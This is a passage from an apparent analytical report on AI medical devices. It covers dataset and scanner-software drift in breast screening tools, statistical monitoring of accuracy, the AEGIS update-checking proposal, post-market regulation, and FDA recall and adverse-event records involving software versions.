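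- **Concept drift:** P(Y | X) changes. Suppose doctors order a blood lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, and a model learns that an order for this test is a warning sign. The hospital then starts testing everyone who is admitted. The same entry in the record now means a much lower chance of sepsis.

Prevalence shift does not change sensitivity or specificity, so it is easy to overlook. In the company's test of Rapid VO, 40% of the scans showed a blockage, and 108 of the 124 alerts (87%) were correct. If a hospital ran the tool on a broader group of patients, of whom only 5% had a blockage, about 35% of the alerts would be correct. Staff who see mostly false alarms may begin to ignore the alerts.

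Real changes often combine these kinds of shift. A new scanner usually counts as covariate shift, but if it makes healthy tissue look the way tumours looked on the old scanner, P(Y | X) has changed too.

### Measured cases in breast screening

The clearest case comes from the breast screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland. Researchers ran Mia 2.0.1, a CE-marked tool from the company Kheiron, on 55,916 screening exams from April 2016 to March 2019. They did this afterwards, so Mia had no influence on care. Mia gives each exam a score between 0 and 1, and a score at or above a threshold means that the woman should come back for more tests. (Screening staff call this a recall, but "callback" avoids confusion with the recall of a device.)

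With Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have called back 47.7% of the women, while the service had called back 5.0%. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on several makes of machine, including Hologic, but nobody had evaluated it on the Hologic model that Grampian used. Mia still ranked the exams well, with an AUC of 0.95, so the main problem was the threshold. Kheiron used 16,204 of the exams to calculate a new one, 0.2938.

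The new threshold exposed a second problem. On four of the five mammography machines, Mia's callback rate jumped partway through the study, on a different date for each machine. The researchers found from the image headers, which record how each image was made, that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Monthly callback rate before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
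|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

Mia itself hadn't changed. The upgrade to the machines' software is by far the most likely cause, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time, and the human readers' rates barely moved. Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each version of the machine software, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. On the exams not used for calibration, Mia now flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 261 for the first human reader. It still called back 13.0% of the women, compared with the reader's 5.4%.

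A hospital that checked its AI software version at any point in this period would have found Mia 2.0.1. The change was in another product, and Kheiron had no update to report.

Google's mammography software had a similar problem in London, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In 2023, two screening services ran it on 9,266 women without using its results, at a threshold the researchers had set with data from 2016. In the first weeks, the software's callback rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, while the first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers chose a stricter threshold after about two weeks of data, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the older data, so the software still ranked the women well and the problem was again the threshold.

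Equipment may partly explain the shift here too. In the older data, the software called back 10.9% of women scanned on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian, and 6.3% of those scanned on an older Hologic machine. But the researchers didn't isolate the cause of the 2023 shift, and some of the shift affected the human readers as well.

Other hospitals could easily have the same problem. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, the majority of those used in the UK's breast screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions and settings. The audit didn't measure how AI performed on the images, and some models may perform well despite the differences.

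### Whether locking a model makes it safer

These cases bear on an older dispute about locked models. Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen argued in *Science* in 2019 that regulators should worry less about plans for future changes to an algorithm and more about whether it stays reliable on new data. They wanted continuous monitoring whether or not the model was locked. A regulator's evidence covers a model used with the patients and equipment of the time, but locking keeps only the model constant. If the patients or equipment change, a locked model can become unsafe, so keeping it in use also carries risk. Freyer and colleagues add that an adaptive model can compensate for changes in patients, clinical practice and measurement, while a static one gradually loses accuracy.

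The usual reply is that unreviewed change is worse. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, notes that an adaptive algorithm may produce outputs the regulator didn't expect when it approved the device. A locked model that fails on a certain scanner will fail in much the same way at every hospital with that scanner, so a manufacturer that finds the fault once can warn them all. If each hospital's copy has learned different things, a fault found in one may not occur in the others, and the same warning may not apply to them.

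A learning model's correct warnings can also distort the data it learns from. Suppose a sepsis model correctly warns doctors, they treat the patient early, and sepsis never develops. The record then looks like a false alarm. A model that learns from such records could gradually stop warning about the patients it helps most.

Experiments provide evidence both for and against updating a deployed model. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, cautious updating did far better than a fixed model when later versions were generally better, but worse when the ranking of versions changed over time. Afdideh and colleagues deliberately retrained their sepsis model on a large batch of corrupted records, and its sensitivity fell from 82.4% to 42.8%. Their checks rejected that version, but a model that updated itself without a test would have deployed it.

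The two sides agree more than they seem to, since Babic and his co-authors didn't ask for unmonitored learning. They differ mainly on how quickly conditions change compared with how quickly anyone can test a new version. If a hospital collects plenty of confirmed diagnoses, frequent updates are easier to defend. For a rare disease, a new version could do harm for years before anyone had enough data to detect it, so a locked model with good monitoring seems safer.

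In both breast screening cases, the researchers also found a compromise, which was to change the threshold and leave the weights alone. But in the United States a new threshold will often need review or an authorised change plan, so a hospital may have to choose between an approved threshold that no longer works and a better one that nobody has authorised.

### Tracking inputs, outputs and diagnoses

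Hospitals and manufacturers can look for data drift by tracking the software's inputs, tracking its outputs, or comparing its outputs with confirmed diagnoses.

Input monitoring compares recent scans or patient records with a reference set from a time when the software worked well. The simplest method is to read the image headers. In Grampian, a short script that checked for new machine software would have raised an alert on the first day of each upgrade. A more general system compares measurements such as image brightness or patients' ages. It can be fast because it doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. But it shows only that the data have changed, and many changes do no harm. It can also miss concept drift, since P(Y | X) may change while the inputs look the same.

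Output monitoring tracks the model's results, usually the share of patients it flags. This would have caught the Grampian problem quickly. If a tool normally flags 10% of women and the rate jumps to 30%, about 25 exams, or roughly two days' work for one Grampian machine, give an 80% chance of detecting the jump, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Output tracking is much weaker at finding missed disease. Suppose 1% of women have cancer, and a tool has a specificity of 95%. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, the share of women it flags falls from 5.85% to 5.80%. Ordinary variation would hide that drop. The London study found large weekly swings in both the software's results and the human readers'. A change in the flag rate is also ambiguous, because the disease may have become more common.

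Comparing outputs with confirmed diagnoses is the only one of these methods that measures accuracy directly, but it needs many more patients. Suppose a tool had a sensitivity of 90% at approval, and a hospital wants to detect a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of patients with the disease that it needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)]²

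The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The sum in the inner brackets is about 0.794. Dividing by 0.05 gives 15.9, and squaring that gives about 250. If 1% of the people scanned have the disease, the hospital needs about 25,000 scans.

The same method gives very different answers for other changes:

| Change to detect | People needed | Scans needed at 1% prevalence |
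|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | 250 with the disease | 25,000 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 70 with the disease | 7,000 |
| Specificity falls from 95% to 90% | 150 without the disease | 150 |

False alarms are therefore much easier to monitor than missed cases. This difference may also affect which problems get published. In Grampian and London, the software flagged too many women, which is hard to overlook, while a tool that had begun to miss cancers would have attracted less attention.

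The Grampian service found 450 cancers at screening in three years, so it would need about 20 months to collect 250. Stroke tools are easier to monitor because blockages are more common among the patients scanned. Rapid VO's change plan permits retraining after a 10% drift. If that means 10 percentage points, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 95.6% to 85.6% would take only about 40 confirmed blockages.

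The figure of 250 is also optimistic, because the formula treats the original 90% as exact, when it was estimated from a limited number of patients. If the approval test and the later check were the same size, each would need about 540 patients with the disease. The calculation also assumes a single check. A hospital that tested a fresh batch each month at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Control charts, which add up evidence over time, can reduce false alarms, but they usually need more data to detect a small change.

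Hospitals could get larger samples by pooling their results, but a pooled figure can hide a problem at one hospital. If one of ten equally busy hospitals upgrades its scanners and the software's sensitivity there drops from 90% to 80%, the average across all ten drops only to 89%.

The diagnoses themselves may arrive late or never. A woman with a clear mammogram doesn't normally have a biopsy, so a missed cancer may come to light only when she develops symptoms or attends her next screening. In the older data from five British screening services, Google's software had a sensitivity of 91.3% when the researchers counted only cancers found at that screening, and 54.1% when they counted cancers found within 39 months. A hospital that compared a figure of the first kind with one of the second would think the software's performance had fallen sharply. A monitoring plan therefore has to define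 a confirmed case and set the length of follow-up in advance.

The software can also distort the count. If doctors order further tests mainly for patients it flags, most of the disease they find will be in those patients, and the software's sensitivity will look higher than it is. One remedy is to have doctors examine a random sample of unflagged patients more closely, but at 1% prevalence even a large sample would contain few missed cases.

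### The AEGIS proposal

Afdideh and colleagues, most of them at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, designed AEGIS to combine this kind of monitoring with decisions about updates. The system trains the model on one set of patient data, tests every version on a second, fixed set that is never used for training, and checks the newest batch for drift. Once experts have checked that batch, it joins the training data for the next version.

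AEGIS assesses a retrained model separately from the version in use, so it can approve the new model and raise an alarm about the old one at the same time. It can approve the retrained model, approve it with extra monitoring, send it for clinical review, or reject it. The alarm warns that the version in use may be unsafe. It goes off if that version's accuracy on the new batch of data is too low or too far below its accuracy on the benchmark, or if the inputs have changed drastically.

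For the sepsis model, AEGIS measures changes in the inputs with a drift score from 0 to 1. It runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of 34 features of the patient record. This test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, for example between the shares of old and new patients with a temperature below any given value. Because 34 tests will produce some false alarms by chance, AEGIS applies a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter. The score appears to be the share of features that changed significantly, since the published values of 0.412 and 0.029 match 14 of 34 and 1 of 34.

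The researchers first built scenarios to trigger each decision. Data from a second hospital gave a drift score of 0.412, and AEGIS approved the new model with extra monitoring. A batch of 100 patients with drastically rescaled values gave a score of 1.0 and set off the alarm, although the new model passed. The large batch of corrupted records led to both a rejection and an alarm. These results show that the rules work as written, but they provide little evidence of how well AEGIS would detect drift that the researchers had not created themselves.

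A second test used a real difference between hospitals. The researchers drew 100 batches of each size from the first hospital and 100 from the second, and compared every batch with a reference set from the first hospital. A score of 0.30 or more counted as drift.

| Patients per batch | Average score, second hospital | Second-hospital batches counted as drift |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.153 | 0% |
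| 200 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.538 | 100% |

No batch from the first hospital reached 0.30, so there were no false alarms, though with 100 batches the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The test worked well with 500 patients and hardly at all with 200.

The table also shows a weakness in the score, which rises with batch size even though the two hospitals differ by the same amount in every row. This happens because a larger batch makes small differences statistically significant. A score of 0.30 means a large change in a small batch but a modest one in a large batch, so a hospital that analysed its patients monthly would need a different threshold from one that did so yearly. Even with 1,000 patients, the score for the difference between the hospitals never reached 0.90, the level at which it sets off the alarm by itself.

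The researchers also tried AEGIS on software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 if the software's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 if the two don't overlap. AEGIS rejected the first two retrained versions. It approved the next five as the score on the benchmark rose from 0.690 to 0.742, and rejected the last five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723.

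Those last rejections are debatable. The eleventh version scored 0.707 on the fixed benchmark but 0.931 on the newest batch, the best result on new patients in the series. The data combined scans taken before surgery with scans taken after treatment, so the later batches may have contained a different mix of patients from the benchmark. If a hospital's patients had changed in that way, AEGIS would have kept an older model in use because the newer one did worse on patients the hospital now rarely saw. If the change was temporary, the rejections were right. Scores on a fixed benchmark can't distinguish these two cases, so someone has to decide from time to time whether the benchmark still represents current patients.

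AEGIS is still a proof of concept, and the researchers tested it only on existing data. Its drift score examines each feature separately, so it can miss a change in the relationship between two features. The score also doesn't measure concept drift directly. AEGIS can detect the resulting fall in accuracy, but only after experts have confirmed the diagnoses, so sample size is again a problem.

### What the law requires after sale

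In the United States, no general rule requires the maker of a 510(k) device to retest its accuracy after sale. The company must investigate complaints, report certain incidents, and collect feedback from users for its risk management. However, under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a company to study a Class II or III device after sale, for example if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for patients. The FDA can also attach conditions to a premarket approval, and a company may commit to monitoring in a change control plan.

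The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires more. Every manufacturer must have a plan for actively collecting data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. For moderate- and high-risk devices, the manufacturer must summarise the results in a periodic safety update report, at least every two years for Class IIa and every year for Classes IIb and III. It must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if the increase could affect the balance of benefit and risk.

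Under the AI Act, the provider must also collect and analyse performance data over the system's lifetime (Article 72), and the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, must monitor its operation (Article 26). For medical devices, the postponement to August 2028 covers these duties too.

Great Britain introduced its own rules on 16 June 2025. They resemble the EU's and require a surveillance plan for every device and periodic reports for devices above the lowest class. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

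None of these laws specifies how many confirmed cases a company must collect or how large a fall in sensitivity it must be able to detect. A European manufacturer could file its yearly report on time with data from only 60 patients who had the disease, too few to reliably detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. A notified body might object, but it could not cite a numerical requirement in the regulation.

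The laws also focus on manufacturers, who often don't have the data needed to detect a fall in performance. The hospital knows when it upgraded a scanner and which patients later turned out to have cancer, but the manufacturer may not find out unless its contract gives it access. Incident reports help little, because a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't normally count as an incident.

### American plans for monitoring

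The FDA has proposed more detailed advice but hasn't finished it. On 7 January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, as Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* (2025) describes. According to Solaiman, the draft discusses plans for detecting data drift after sale. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents it will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that it had moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027. The FDA therefore aims to finish the guidance, which won't be binding, by the end of September 2027.

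On 30 September 2025, the FDA also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, explains that the agency wanted methods already in practical use, including ways to detect changes in inputs and outputs. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. A request for comment creates no duties, and the FDA hasn't followed it with a rule. (In August 2026, the FDA (2026) put similar questions about generative devices in a separate discussion paper.)

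On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work as developing a method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI was then still looking for hospitals to take part, and he gave no timetable or budget. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to AI and has begun to receive reports, but these depend on somebody noticing a problem.

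The American College of Radiology already runs a registry, Assess-AI, which collects results from AI tools at participating sites and compares them with radiologists' reports. Reports are available within hours or days, so the registry can work much faster than one that relies on biopsies. But agreement with a radiologist's report is weaker evidence than a confirmed diagnosis, because the radiologist can miss the same tumour as the software and may have seen the software's answer before writing the report.

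A hospital that detects a fall in accuracy also has to act on it. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before buying a tool, who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and deciding when it is safe to turn back on. The last may be the hardest after data drift, because the manufacturer may have no faulty code to fix. The hospital would need a new threshold or a retrained model, and enough confirmed cases from its own patients to show that the change worked.

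## What recalls show about changed and wrong versions

A manufacturer that finds a fault in a device already in use may have to recall it. Recall notices are public and often name the affected software versions, so they are one of the few places outsiders can look for version drift and faulty updates.

### How a recall arises

Under US rules, a recall is a company's removal or correction of a product that breaks the law seriously enough for the FDA to take legal action. A recalled device often stays where it is. For software, the correction may be a patch, or at first just a letter warning users about the fault.

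The company usually starts the process. It learns of a fault from complaints or its own tests, decides what to do and writes to its customers. If it is acting to reduce a risk to health, it must also report the action to the FDA within 10 working days. The FDA assesses the hazard, decides whether the product breaks the law and, if so, puts the recall in one of three classes:

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable chance that the product will cause serious health problems or death.
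- **Class II:** the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or serious harm is possible but unlikely.
- **Class III:** the product is unlikely to cause harm.

The FDA can order a recall if a company refuses to act, but it rarely needs to. Every device recall was voluntary during the period covered by an agency report that FDAnews (2014) published. Classifying a recall can take months, so the FDA now issues early alerts about potentially serious problems, and its public list separates these alerts from confirmed recalls.

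### Software changes as a cause

Each record also gives a cause, which the FDA picks from a standard list. Chen, Teng and colleagues, in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found 42 causes in the records for 510(k) devices. Many have nothing to do with software, such as "packaging" or "employee error". Six are specific to software. The study compared recalls of 878 AI devices cleared up to March 2024 with recalls of all other 510(k) devices:

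| FDA cause | Recalls of other 510(k) devices | Recalls of AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 3,103 | 68 |
| Software design change | 157 | 4 |
| Software change control | 126 | 3 |
| Software design (manufacturing process) | 125 | 0 |
| Software manufacturing or deployment | 111 | 0 |
| Software in the use environment | 93 | 0 |
| All six | 3,715 of 43,100 (8.6%) | 75 of 162 (46.3%) |

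Judging by their names, the recall cause "software design change" covers faulty changes, and "software change control" covers changes the company managed badly, for instance by releasing them without proper tests. Together they account for 7 of the 162 AI recalls, or 4.3%. A wrong version installed at a hospital would probably fall under "manufacturing or deployment", but no AI recall has that cause.

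The 4.3% is uncertain, partly because companies were still investigating 37 of the AI recalls. The share is 5.6% without those recalls, and would be 27% if all 37 turned out to involve a software change. The figure also doesn't measure how many updates were faulty, because a company may list "software design" as the cause of a bug that arrived with an update.

Chen and colleagues also count changes to manufacturing processes, suppliers and labels. Including these brings the total to 11 of the 162 AI recalls (6.8%), compared with 4.9% for other 510(k) devices. They describe the AI share as relatively high, but a rate of 4.9% would give about eight recalls out of 162, so the difference could easily be chance.

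The study also compared AI devices with software devices in general, but it found the recalls for the general group partly by searching the records for the word "software", including in the cause field. Any recall with a software cause therefore entered that group automatically, which inflates the group's share of software causes (39%). As a result, the study can't show whether AI devices have more software faults than other software devices do.

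In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number separately, which gave 182 recalls, and sorted these by cause using their own categories. Of the 182, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 a delay or loss of function, 14 physical hazards and 13 biochemical hazards. That leaves two for the remaining category, changes after the device reached the market.

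Both studies therefore attribute only a few percent of AI recalls to changes. Lee and colleagues also report that 79 of the 182 recalls (43.4%) began within a year of clearance. This timing fits the low share because a defect in the original version is present from the first day, while a faulty update can cause harm only after its release. But some companies update their software within months, so the timing is only weak evidence.

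Devices without reported clinical validation also had higher odds of a recall (odds ratio 2.8, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If poor testing before clearance explains this, the fault was often in the approved version, and a hospital that kept that version unchanged would have kept the fault. The study can't establish the cause. Publicly traded companies had even higher odds of a recall (odds ratio 5.9), perhaps because they rush products to market, as the researchers suggest, or because they sell more units and hear about more faults.

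High-risk devices show a similar pattern. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, describes a study of 193 devices with premarket approval. The study traced 71.7% of recalls to causes that arose before approval and 10.6% to causes that arose afterwards. Most of these devices were implants, though, and a company can't update a device like a heart valve every few months as it can software.

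### Recalls that have little to do with AI

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within 458 days of authorisation. The study doesn't report what share of recalls came from software changes. It does show what kind of product companies recall:

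| Type of AI device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Two-thirds of the recalled devices therefore contained hardware, and the fault may have been unrelated to the model. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, another study of FDA-cleared products, lists recalls for low battery life and for noise loud enough to damage hearing. It attributes 85 of 113 AI recalls (75.2%) to software, compared with 46.3% in the study by Chen and colleagues. The two studies cover different recalls, but the gap also suggests that the share attributed to software depends heavily on who classifies the recalls.

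Software-only products may have fewer recalls because they have fewer parts that can fail. Their makers can also fix many faults with an ordinary update, which may never enter the recall database.

Ren and colleagues also looked for problems that tend to accompany recalls. They searched reports to the FDA and safety notices from 18 European countries, and recorded whether each device had ever had each kind of problem. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them (38.7%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). After adjustment for other factors, the hazard of a recall was 3.3 times as high for devices with these problems (95% credible interval 0.97 to 10.7).

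The study recorded whether a problem had ever come up, not whether it came before the recall or caused it. Its data therefore don't support the paper's summary, which describes use-related problems as the most frequent trigger of recalls. Some of the European notices may also have announced the same corrective action as the American recall, which would make the link between them partly circular.

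None of these studies checked whether the recalled software was the version that the FDA had reviewed. For that, it is necessary to read individual notices, which fall into roughly four kinds:

- **Wrong version:** the device runs software or settings other than those approved for it.
- **Faulty update:** the company meant to release this version, but a change introduced a defect.
- **Original defect:** the fault was there from the product's or feature's first release.
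- **Failure around the software:** the analysis works, but something else goes wrong, such as a data connection or the instructions.

The notices below illustrate these kinds, but can't show how common each one is.

### Wrong versions

The clearest AI case involved a single copy of CARA, software from the Canadian company Diagnos that analyses images of the retina. In January 2022, Diagnos told a customer in California to stop using version 4.7.2 immediately because the FDA had cleared only version 1.2.1. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2022), the newer version had AI-based features that "potentially lack appropriate market approval". The record includes no mention of wrong results.

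The problem was that the company had supplied a version the FDA hadn't cleared. The product identifier contains "4.7.2", so the software seems to have matched its label, and as far as the record shows, nobody had installed the wrong file by accident.

The FDA gave the cause as "No Marketing Application". Chen and colleagues found no AI recall with that cause, but their data cover 2022, so they probably missed this one. They started from the FDA's list of AI devices, and if version 1.2.1 contained no AI, there was no reason for the list to include CARA. Any study that starts from that list can miss a product that gained AI through an unauthorised update.

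The best-documented installation error involved infusion pumps, not AI. Baxter sells two generations of an infusion pump, V6 and V8, each with software written for its own pumping mechanism. In June 2025, the company warned that 14 V6 pumps might contain V8 software and 28 V8 pumps might contain V6 software. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Recall* explains that a mismatched pump could deliver too much or too little of a drug, especially over a long infusion. The menus also differ, so a nurse trained on one generation could misprogram the other. As of 12 June, Baxter knew of no serious injuries or deaths.

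This was a Class I recall, though it covered only 42 pumps. Both programs were genuine Baxter software, so checking the manufacturer's signature alone wouldn't have caught the mistake. Baxter asked hospitals to find the pumps by serial number and read the software version on the start-up screen, which should begin with 6 on a V6 pump and 8 on a V8 pump. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Baxter SIGMA Spectrum Infusion Pump V6* (2025) lists the cause as "Employee error", so a search of only the six software causes would miss both this recall and CARA.

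A larger recall covered 613 Zyno infusion pumps, which also had no AI. MedTech Dive reports that the pumps contained incorrect software that the company hadn't validated. The fault could affect essential safety functions, including alarm volume and the detection of air in the line.

A device can also have the right software and the wrong settings. Hologic's Genius Review Station is a workstation for examining digital images of cell samples, in a system that uses AI to select cells for review. Consumer Recalls USA's *Hologic, Inc recalls Brand Name* reproduces a recall notice for workstations on which somebody had disabled a program that manages the display and changed its calibration settings. The correction was to restore the "validated configuration" and remind users to follow the manual, which suggests that the changes happened at the customers' sites. The version number was presumably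 correct throughout, and the model may have been working perfectly while the person checking its selections saw a poorer image.

### Faulty updates

Clear AI examples of faulty updates are hard to find because recall notices seldom state whether the recalled version was the one the FDA had reviewed. Baxter's pumps again provide a clear example without AI. In 2023, pumps upgraded to versions 8.01.01 and 9.02.01 gave false alarms for a blocked line, so a hospital that had installed the upgrade promptly was worse off than one that had not. ONS Voice, a news site for oncology nurses, reports that the alarms could interrupt treatment and tire staff, and that the FDA also put this recall in Class I.

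Some recalls list "software design change" as the cause. In April 2026, ICU Medical warned hospitals that version 1.0.3 of its Plum Solo pump, which has no AI, might not alert a nurse who entered a dose outside the recommended range. The FDA record attributes the problem to a design change but doesn't describe the change.

Sometimes a recall's version numbers are a better guide to when a fault was introduced than the stated cause. After combining two scans that covered different areas of the body, the imaging program MIM could show a falsely high tracer uptake, which doctors use to judge how active a tumour is. RecallCheck's *MIM software; System, Image Processing, Radiological* (2025), a copy of the recall, lists 352 units and versions 7.2.0 to 7.2.6. The clearance listed in FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MIM* (2025), K071964, has a number from 2007. If earlier releases didn't have the fault,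 it was introduced in 7.2.0, years after that clearance, and remained in the next six releases. All seven versions share one device identifier. The notice doesn't present MIM as an AI product.

The same reasoning fails for Caption Health's heart software, which does use AI. It uses ultrasound video to estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. In May 2021, the company found that version 1.2.0 could include unintended video frames in the calculation and give a wrong estimate. It asked users of the 15 affected systems to review every estimate carefully until it could update the software.

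FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction Software* (2021) gives the cause as "Software design". It links to a clearance but doesn't show which version the FDA cleared. If the agency cleared 1.2.0, it had reviewed a faulty product, but if it cleared 1.1, an update probably introduced the fault. The record is otherwise unusually exact, because it follows "1.2.0" with a code, "85ela410", that looks like a build number. If the public clearance included such a code too, comparing them could show whether the FDA had cleared the recalled version.

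### Original defects

RayStation, from the Swedish company RaySearch, helps hospitals plan radiotherapy. One function uses deep learning to outline organs on a scan. Staff can then modify an outline, for example by expanding it to leave a safety margin around a tumour. In January 2021, RaySearch warned that modifying these deep-learning outlines gave incorrect results. According to the FDA record, the cause was "Software design", and staff who relied on radiation doses calculated from such an outline could approve an unsuitable treatment plan.

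RegDataLab's *Z-2039-2023 Class II Terminated* (2023), a copy of the recall record, lists nine affected releases, from 8B to 10B, on five systems. The fault probably dates from the first release with the deep-learning function, though the notice doesn't confirm this. The error appeared when staff used the outlining model and the geometry tools one after the other, so each may have worked correctly by itself. Each hospital could have been running exactly the release RaySearch intended. Going back to an earlier release would have helped only if that release was older than 8B.

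### Failures around the software

iRhythm's Zio AT heart monitor sends recordings to the company's software, which TechNation describes as a deep-learning algorithm. In September 2022, iRhythm recalled the monitor's manual and information pamphlet in a Class II recall of 1,443 units. RegDataLab's *Z-0183-2023 Class II Ongoing* (2022) gives two of the reasons. Alerts about rhythm disorders that needed action didn't go out until staff had finished registering the patient. Each patch was also limited to 100 transmissions for episodes in which the patient reported symptoms and 500 for other episodes.

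Even a perfectly accurate algorithm can't warn a doctor about a recording it never receives. The correction was new labelling, which told users about the limits but didn't remove them. In its 2023 warning letter, the FDA objected to a separate issue, a change to the algorithm.

RayStation had a similar problem. Its connection to a data system from another company, Accuray, could give two images the same identification code, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2488-2025* (2025). Other software uses these codes to tell images apart, so it could confuse the two even if RayStation had analysed both correctly.

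### What the recall records miss

The stated causes come mostly from the manufacturers. Chen and colleagues explain that the company investigates the fault under its own quality system, and the FDA checks whether the company's reasoning makes sense. A company may prefer to report "software design" rather than admit it released an update without proper tests, and outsiders can't check. The FDA can revise the cause until it closes the recall.

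Many changes never become recalls. The FDA distinguishes a recall, which corrects a product that breaks the law, from an enhancement, which improves a product that was already acceptable. In its guidance, the FDA acknowledges that companies may have trouble telling the two apart. At a November 2014 webinar, an FDA official said manufacturers had worried that improving a device might make the ones already in use count as violations.

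With AI, it can be especially hard to tell an enhancement from a repair. If a retrained stroke model catches 94% of blockages and the old one caught 90%, the company can reasonably call the new version an enhancement. But if the old version caught 94% until a bad update lowered it to 90%, the same release repairs a defect. The hospital may get the same note about "improved performance" in both cases. When a company corrects a device but has no duty to report the correction, US rules require only that it keep a record of its reasons for not reporting. Lee and colleagues' study leaves out updates that weren't labelled as recalls, which they list as a limitation.

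The records are also a poor guide to how long hospitals keep running faulty versions. In the same study, 108 of the 182 recalls (59.3%) were still open in November 2024, and 20 had been open for more than three years. A recall can stay open because some hospitals haven't installed the correction or because the FDA hasn't finished the paperwork. The recall of CARA stayed open for 29 months, although it concerned one copy and the customer had been told to stop using it immediately. The public report on RayStation's outlining fault is dated two days after the FDA closed the recall and almost two and a half years after RaySearch warned its customers.

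A wrong version can lead to a recall only if somebody notices it. Baxter's pumps had visible signs of the problem: the start-up screen showed the wrong version number, and the menus were unfamiliar. An AI tool with an old weights file might look exactly like the approved version and return plausible results for every patient. It could even show the correct version number, if that number came from a separate settings file. The small number of wrong-version recalls is therefore weak evidence that hospitals rarely run the wrong version.

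## What adverse-event reports show and miss

A fault that never leads to a recall may still appear in MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's public database of reports about device malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Most reports describe a single event, but a series of them could in principle reveal that a stroke tool had begun to miss blockages after an update.

### Who has to report

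Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" all have reporting duties. User facilities include hospitals and nursing homes, but not doctors' offices.

| Who | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer |
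| Hospital | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | To the manufacturer within 10 working days | No duty |
| Doctors and patients | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The duty to report begins when the available information reasonably suggests that the device *may* have caused or contributed to the harm, so a company that files a report is not admitting fault.

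The rule on malfunctions can leave version drift unreported. Suppose a hospital engineer finds that a server has been running last year's model for six months, and no patient seems to have been harmed. The hospital doesn't have to report this to anyone. If the engineer tells the manufacturer anyway, the company has to decide whether the wrong version counts as a malfunction, and whether a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

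### No field for the software version

The FDA's reporting form has fields for the type and date of the event, a written description, and the reporter's occupation. To identify the device, it has fields for the brand name, manufacturer, expiry date, unique device identifier (UDI), and the model, catalogue, serial and lot numbers. It has no separate field for the software version or the AI model's weights.

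The version may still appear in the lot field or the second part of the UDI, because US rules treat a software version as a kind of lot, and some reporters mention it in the description. The manufacturer has to supply the identifying numbers only if it knows them or can reasonably find them. The share of AI device reports that include the version is unknown. The fullest study of missing data in these reports examined four fields, none of which identifies the software.

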